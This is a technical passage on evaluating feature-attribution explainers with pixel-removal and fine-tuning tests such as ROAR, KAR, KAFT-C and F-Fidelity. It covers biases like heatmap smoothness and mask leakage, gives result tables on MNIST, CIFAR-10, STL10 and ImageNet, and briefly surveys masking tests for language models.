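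Hooker and colleagues' results fit this expectation. With 10% of the pixels kept, each of the three basic explainers beat all six versions of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on all three data sets, though the smallest gap on ImageNet was only 0.08 points. Four of those versions scored below random pixels on ImageNet at 10% but above them at 30%, perhaps because the region was then large enough to include most of the object. Leakage through the mask could also explain the basic explainers' lead, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

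Switching from ROAR to KAR, as Cai and colleagues recommend, may therefore replace a bias toward smooth heatmaps with a bias toward scattered ones. Confirming this would require running KAR on blurred heatmaps.

### Checking for the bias

One check is to blur every explainer's heatmaps with the same filter and repeat the test. If one explainer leads another only before blurring, the lead probably came from the smoothness of its heatmaps. With ROAR, this check requires retraining networks for each blurred version, but with ROAD it takes little compute.

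Another check is to use random rectangles as a control alongside the usual scattered random pixels. With five removal fractions and five runs each, this takes 25 more networks per data set, however many explainers the tester compares. KAR needs a separate version in which the rectangle stays visible, because removing a rectangle leaves a frame visible instead. An explainer with smooth heatmaps should be required to beat the rectangles, since it may beat scattered pixels only because its top-ranked pixels are close together.

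A rectangle still only roughly matches the shape of a real heatmap. Applying each picture's mask to a different, randomly chosen picture would preserve the shapes exactly while breaking their connection to the content. This control would still hide the bird fairly often, because photographers tend to put birds near the middle.

Song, Cha and Seo recommend reporting the total variation of each explainer's heatmaps next to its accuracy. This check takes the least compute, since it requires no extra training, and it lets readers see whether the explainers' ranking simply follows the smoothness of their heatmaps. Subtracting the effect of total variation from the scores would be a mistake, though. If the model relies on whole objects, an accurate heatmap will be smooth, so the correction would penalise accuracy.

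## Replacing full retraining with fine-tuning

A tester who downloads a pretrained network usually can't run ROAR or KAR on it, because both tests require repeating the original training on altered data. Generating heatmaps for the whole training set adds more computation. Cai and colleagues instead propose briefly fine-tuning the explained model's own weights on a small set of altered images.

### Three fine-tuning tests

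- KAFT (Keep And Fine-Tune) hides the features with the lowest signed scores first, as KAR does. The tester alters 20% of the training images and trains all layers on them for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. Higher accuracy is better.
- KAFT-C is the same test, except that the tester updates only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the hidden layers' output into class scores. It uses 10% of the training images and 10 epochs.
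- |RAFT-C| (Remove And Fine-Tune) hides the features with the largest scores first, ignoring sign, and also updates only the head. Lower accuracy is better.

Cai and colleagues estimate that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KAR, assuming a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs. The actual saving depends on how long the original training took. Their networks trained for 30 epochs on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL10, so KAFT-C processed 30, 80 and 300 times fewer training images. KAFT-C reduces the number of heatmaps by a smaller factor. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, the number falls from 1.33 million to 178,000, a factor of 7.5.

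### What freezing the hidden layers changes

The hidden layers of a ResNet-50 turn a picture x into a list h(x) of 2,048 numbers, and the head computes the class scores as W h(x) + b. Under KAFT-C, only W and b change. High accuracy therefore means the old hidden layers still respond to the kept pixels in a way that separates the classes, whereas under KAR it means only that some new network can classify the pictures from those pixels.

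Cai and colleagues argue that training only a new head on frozen hidden layers ties the test more closely to the explained model and reduces the problem of redundant features. In the earlier film review, a new head can't use "liked" if the hidden layers don't respond to the word. But the hidden layers can represent a property that the old head barely used, and a new head can then use it. Freezing also doesn't rule out leakage through the mask. The head still trains on masks that depend on the explained model's predictions, and it can learn from those masks if the hidden layers respond to their shape.

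Freezing also leaves much of the distribution shift in place, because the hidden layers have never processed images with missing pixels. With a random 90% of the pixels hidden on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63% after full retraining, 42% under KAFT and 19% under KAFT-C, compared with 10% for guessing. Missing information can't explain the 44-point gap between full retraining and KAFT-C, since the retrained network reached 63% on the same kind of image. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with only its head tuned reached 12.98%. Hooker and colleagues had measured 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with full retraining, so head-only tuning is much closer to an inference-time test than to KAR.

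### Results on small images

The table gives accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels hidden, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Data set | Ranking | KAFT (higher is better) | KAFT-C (higher is better) | RAFT-C by magnitude (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 55.95 ± 2.23 | 32.87 ± 0.24 | 32.87 ± 0.24 |
| MNIST | Input gradient | 87.55 ± 0.64 | 59.15 ± 0.21 | 22.07 ± 0.37 |
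| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 94.77 ± 0.09 | 74.22 ± 0.19 | 23.05 ± 0.51 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 98.95 ± 0.06 | 96.47 ± 0.03 | 11.35 ± 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 42.17 ± 1.33 | 19.12 ± 0.38 | 19.12 ± 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 46.35 ± 2.32 | 19.81 ± 0.56 | 20.04 ± 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad | 62.52 ± 1.49 | 23.89 ± 0.17 | 20.30 ± 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 69.99 ± 2.60 | 31.57 ± 0.05 | 19.65 ± 0.34 |
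| STL10 | Random | 33.86 ± 1.19 | 15.30 ± 0.55 | 15.30 ± 0.55 |
| STL10 | Input gradient | 36.26 ± 1.71 | 19.23 ± 0.88 | 13.20 ± 0.76 |
| STL10 | SmoothGrad | 37.01 ± 2.32 | 19.59 ± 0.70 | 14.50 ± 0.50 |
| STL10 | Integrated Gradients | 42.57 ± 5.08 | 36.26 ± 1.13 | 13.16 ± 0.47 |

Cai and colleagues report that all their lowest-first tests rank the explainers in the same order, however much of the network each test updates. This is true of average accuracy, with Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the input gradient third. On STL10, however, the gap between SmoothGrad and the input gradient is smaller than the standard deviations under both KAFT and KAFT-C.

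The results for |RAFT-C| are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 points above the random control for all three explainers, so hiding their highest-scored pixels did slightly less damage than hiding random ones. The input gradient also had a lower average than SmoothGrad on all three data sets, reversing their order under KAFT-C.

The best score in the last column, 11.35% on MNIST, is somewhat suspect. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images show a 1, so the network was evidently predicting 1 for every image. With a black baseline, hiding the top 90% of pixels by attribution magnitude erases the whole digit, because every black pixel has an attribution of zero. Ranking the pixels by brightness would also erase the digit, without using the network.

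### The area between the curves

To summarise both tests in one number, Cai and colleagues use the area between the two accuracy curves. Let K(t) be the accuracy under KAFT-C at removal fraction t, and R(t) the accuracy under |RAFT-C|. The following sum reproduces their published ImageNet scores:

ΔAcc = 0.1 × Σ [K(t) − R(t)], for t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

A random ranking scores zero on average, and higher scores are better. Unlike DiffROAR, ΔAcc combines two different rankings, because K uses signed scores and R uses magnitudes.

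| Data set | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |

Integrated Gradients has by far the largest area on each data set. Despite this good score, it does not beat random removal at t = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, so a tester should report the curves as well as the area.

### ImageNet: ResNet-50 and Swin-T

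Cai and colleagues ran the two head-only tests on two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 with 76.13% accuracy and Swin-T with 81.47%. Swin-T is a small transformer that processes a picture as a grid of patches. They added Gradient times Input and two variants of Integrated Gradients: Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to each point on the path. The table gives percentage accuracy with 40% of the pixels hidden and ΔAcc for the whole curve.

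| Ranking | ResNet-50: keep | ResNet-50: remove | ResNet-50: ΔAcc | Swin-T: keep | Swin-T: remove | Swin-T: ΔAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 0 | 51.62 | 51.62 | 0 |
| Input gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 2.84 | 49.65 | 54.43 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 9.58 | 43.77 | 29.82 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times Input | 46.20 | 29.21 | 13.04 | 55.90 | 53.51 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 21.50 | 57.39 | 54.91 | 3.31 |
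| Expected Gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 20.73 | 67.75 | 50.36 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 30.07 | 69.33 | 38.52 | 30.05 |

On the ResNet-50, SmoothGrad was nearly the best explainer in the remove test but the worst in the keep test, where it did 9 points worse than random pixels. This is probably because KAFT-C ranks pixels by signed score, so it first hides those with strongly negative gradients, which can still be evidence for the class. Multiplying by the input gives the sign a clearer meaning, which helps Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients.

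Integrated Gradients dropped from 21.50 on the ResNet-50 to 3.31 on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues call this a performance collapse and describe the method's curves as nearly indistinguishable from random in both removal orders. That description fits the remove test, where its accuracy stayed within 3.3 points of random and was worse than random at five of the nine removal fractions. But in the keep test it beat random at all nine fractions, by 1.7 to 6.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 or less. Its lead on the ResNet-50 was as large as 16.9 points, so the method became much weaker on Swin-T but not useless.

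### Gradient saturation and cancellation

Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the collapse. The first is gradient saturation. If the output is flat along most of the path from the baseline to the image, most of the sampled gradients come from the flat part, and Integrated Gradients behaves like Gradient times Input, which uses the gradient at a single point. The two methods did score similarly on Swin-T. But gradients of exactly zero would not distort the result, because the steep part would still contribute its full share. Saturation distorts the result only if the gradients in the flat part are noisy or too few sample points fall on the steep part.

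The second suggested cause is cancellation between features. In Cai and colleagues' example, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero for the input (1, 1), because the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂, 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂), are both zero at every point (α, α) on the straight path from the baseline (0, 0).

They credit the success of Smoothed Integrated Gradients to noise moving the sample points off the straight path, but this doesn't help in their own example. With noise ε₁ and ε₂ added to the two features, the derivative becomes 2(ε₁ − ε₂), which still averages to zero. Averaging over other paths fails too. A path that changes x₁ first gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, and a path that changes x₂ first reverses these scores, so each feature's average is zero.

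The smoothness of the heatmaps may explain more. SmoothGrad uses no baseline, yet its ΔAcc on Swin-T was over four times that of Integrated Gradients, and it did best in the remove test. Averaging over noise tends to produce smoother heatmaps, which have an advantage in remove tests.

### Telling an explainer's failure from the test's

Swin-T may use the regions that Integrated Gradients marked, even though they look uninformative. Covering them one at a time in the image and running the original model would show whether its predictions change.

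Other checks could separate the possible causes:

1. Add up the Integrated Gradients scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′), which it should equal by completeness. If the totals differ, or if more steps along the path improve the result, the tester has used too few steps.
2. Fine-tune all of Swin-T's layers on the same altered images. If Integrated Gradients then clearly beats random, the frozen layers were probably at fault.
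3. Blur the heatmaps and repeat the test. A large improvement would suggest that the shape of the hidden regions matters.
4. Train a Swin-T on images with a known answer, such as BlockMNIST, and test the correct ranking. If it scores no better than random, the test has failed.

### Training a model to tolerate missing pixels

Training a network on randomly damaged images should make it more robust to the damage in an occlusion test. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) add such damage during the original training, to half of the mini-batches (the small groups of images used in each training step). For each of these batches, they draw a probability between 0 and a maximum (30% for ImageNet and Food-101) and set each pixel to zero with that probability. They also set some squares up to 10 pixels wide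 to zero. After training, they run an ordinary inference-time test in both removal orders, using the same network for every explainer.

The random damage lowered accuracy on intact images from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101. Brocki and Chung score an explainer by the area between its lowest-first and highest-first curves, but their curves plot the raw class score instead of accuracy. The table gives the areas on Food-101.

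| Explainer | Ordinary training | Training with random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, magnitude | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient times Input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times Input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The augmentation changes which rankings do best. Hiding pixels with negative attribution scores immediately lowered the class score in the ordinary network, but first raised it in the augmented network, as it should if those pixels are evidence against the class. Brocki and Chung conclude that the rapid changes of sign in gradient heatmaps may describe the model correctly, but their measure favours signed rankings because it tracks the class score rather than accuracy.

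SmoothGrad did at least as well as Integrated Gradients here when its scores were multiplied by the input. Its poor results under KAFT-C may come from leaving out that multiplication rather than from the lack of a path or baseline.

All the basic explainers beat random removal in this test, unlike in ROAR. Brocki and Chung suspect the difference arises because ROAR uses a new model. Their test can't check a model already trained without augmentation, and random damage may not prepare a network for the removal of pixels chosen by an explainer.

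### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) fine-tunes a copy of an existing model on images with up to a fraction β of their features hidden at random. Random masks don't leak information about the class, and the same fine-tuned copy is used to evaluate all explainers.

The tester then hides a random selection of an explainer's top s features. The number hidden is the smaller of αs and βn, where n is the total number of features, so it never exceeds the share used in fine-tuning. The defaults are α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the limit is 102 pixels, so the tester hides 50 pixels if s is 100, and 102 instead of 250 if s is 500. The score is the average drop in accuracy over 50 random selections. The tester computes a second score in the same way from the features outside the top s, where a smaller drop is better.

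Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding increasing amounts of noise to a heatmap, so that the correct order of the resulting heatmaps was known. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and the order from highest-first removal, with the sign reversed so that 1 means perfect agreement. R-Fidelity hides random selections in the same way, without fine-tuning the model.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
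|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference-time test | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM heatmaps in almost exactly the wrong order on CIFAR-100, giving better scores to noisier ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possible training problems. Smoothness can't be the cause, since it would have favoured the clean heatmaps. Most of F-Fidelity's advantage comes from hiding random selections, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. With lowest-first removal, all four tests recovered the correct order in all four cases, which supports KAR. But added noise is easy to detect, and the experiment doesn't show whether a test can detect a clean heatmap that misrepresents the model.

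Fine-tuning greatly reduces the distribution shift. With a random 10% of pixels hidden on CIFAR-100, the original ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the fine-tuned copy's stayed at 72.97%. Larger values of β made the copy more tolerant of hidden pixels but lowered its agreement with the original model's predictions.

On Tiny ImageNet with two explainers, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. Each additional explainer adds about 550 seconds to F-Fidelity and 3,700 to ROAR, even when ROAR retrains only one network per explainer.

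*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves every layer of the model unchanged and applies a correction Wz + b to the class scores z. The tester fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the model's prediction for the intact input. KAFT-C instead fits the head to the correct label, which may differ from the model's prediction. The 2026 paper reports results competitive with retraining.

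### Large language models

Recent tests on large language models mostly keep the weights fixed and differ in how they hide text. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from the input of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention to tokens without deleting them, so the other tokens keep their positions. It does this in both removal orders, for up to 20% of the context.

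*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removing whole tokens can cause distribution shift by producing inputs unlike the training data, and favours softer changes of equal strength for every explainer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers a masking test valid only if the model saw masked contexts in training. The RoBERTa model in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* meets this condition.

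Some text models tolerate missing words without special training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, hiding 10% of the tokens in film reviews lowered an LSTM's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%, and the ordinary inference-time test recovered the correct order almost perfectly. A small transformer's accuracy fell further, from 80.85% to 73.28%. These models were far smaller than Llama 3, so a tester should measure a large model's tolerance before relying on it.

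An explanation can score well on masking and still be incomplete. On a hate-speech data set, *DMDIntel* found that masking the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy a lot, but the method concentrated on a few explicit terms and missed important context.

### Choosing a version by budget

A useful first step is to hide a random 5% and 10% of the features and measure the explained model's accuracy. If accuracy barely changes, an ordinary inference-time test may be enough for small removal fractions. If it falls sharply, the choice between full retraining and fine-tuning depends on how much compute the tester has for training.

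| What the tester can afford | Suitable test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No training | ROAD for images, at under 1% of ROAR's running time | The filled images still differ from the training data |
| Training the last layer only | KAFT-C together with its magnitude-ranked remove version | The hidden layers still face unfamiliar images |
| One fine-tuning run for all explainers | F-Fidelity | It hides only a small share of the features at a time |
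| Training a new model before explaining it | Feature perturbation augmentation | It slightly lowers accuracy and can't check an existing model |
| Fine-tuning for every explainer and removal fraction | KAFT | The masks can leak the class |
| Full retraining, usually on small images or tables | KAR and magnitude-ranked ROAR | The new model may use different features |

Testers with many explainers can screen them all with F-Fidelity or KAFT-C, then fully retrain for the two or three best at a single removal fraction, with several runs and a random control. If full retraining changes their order, the testers should report both results.
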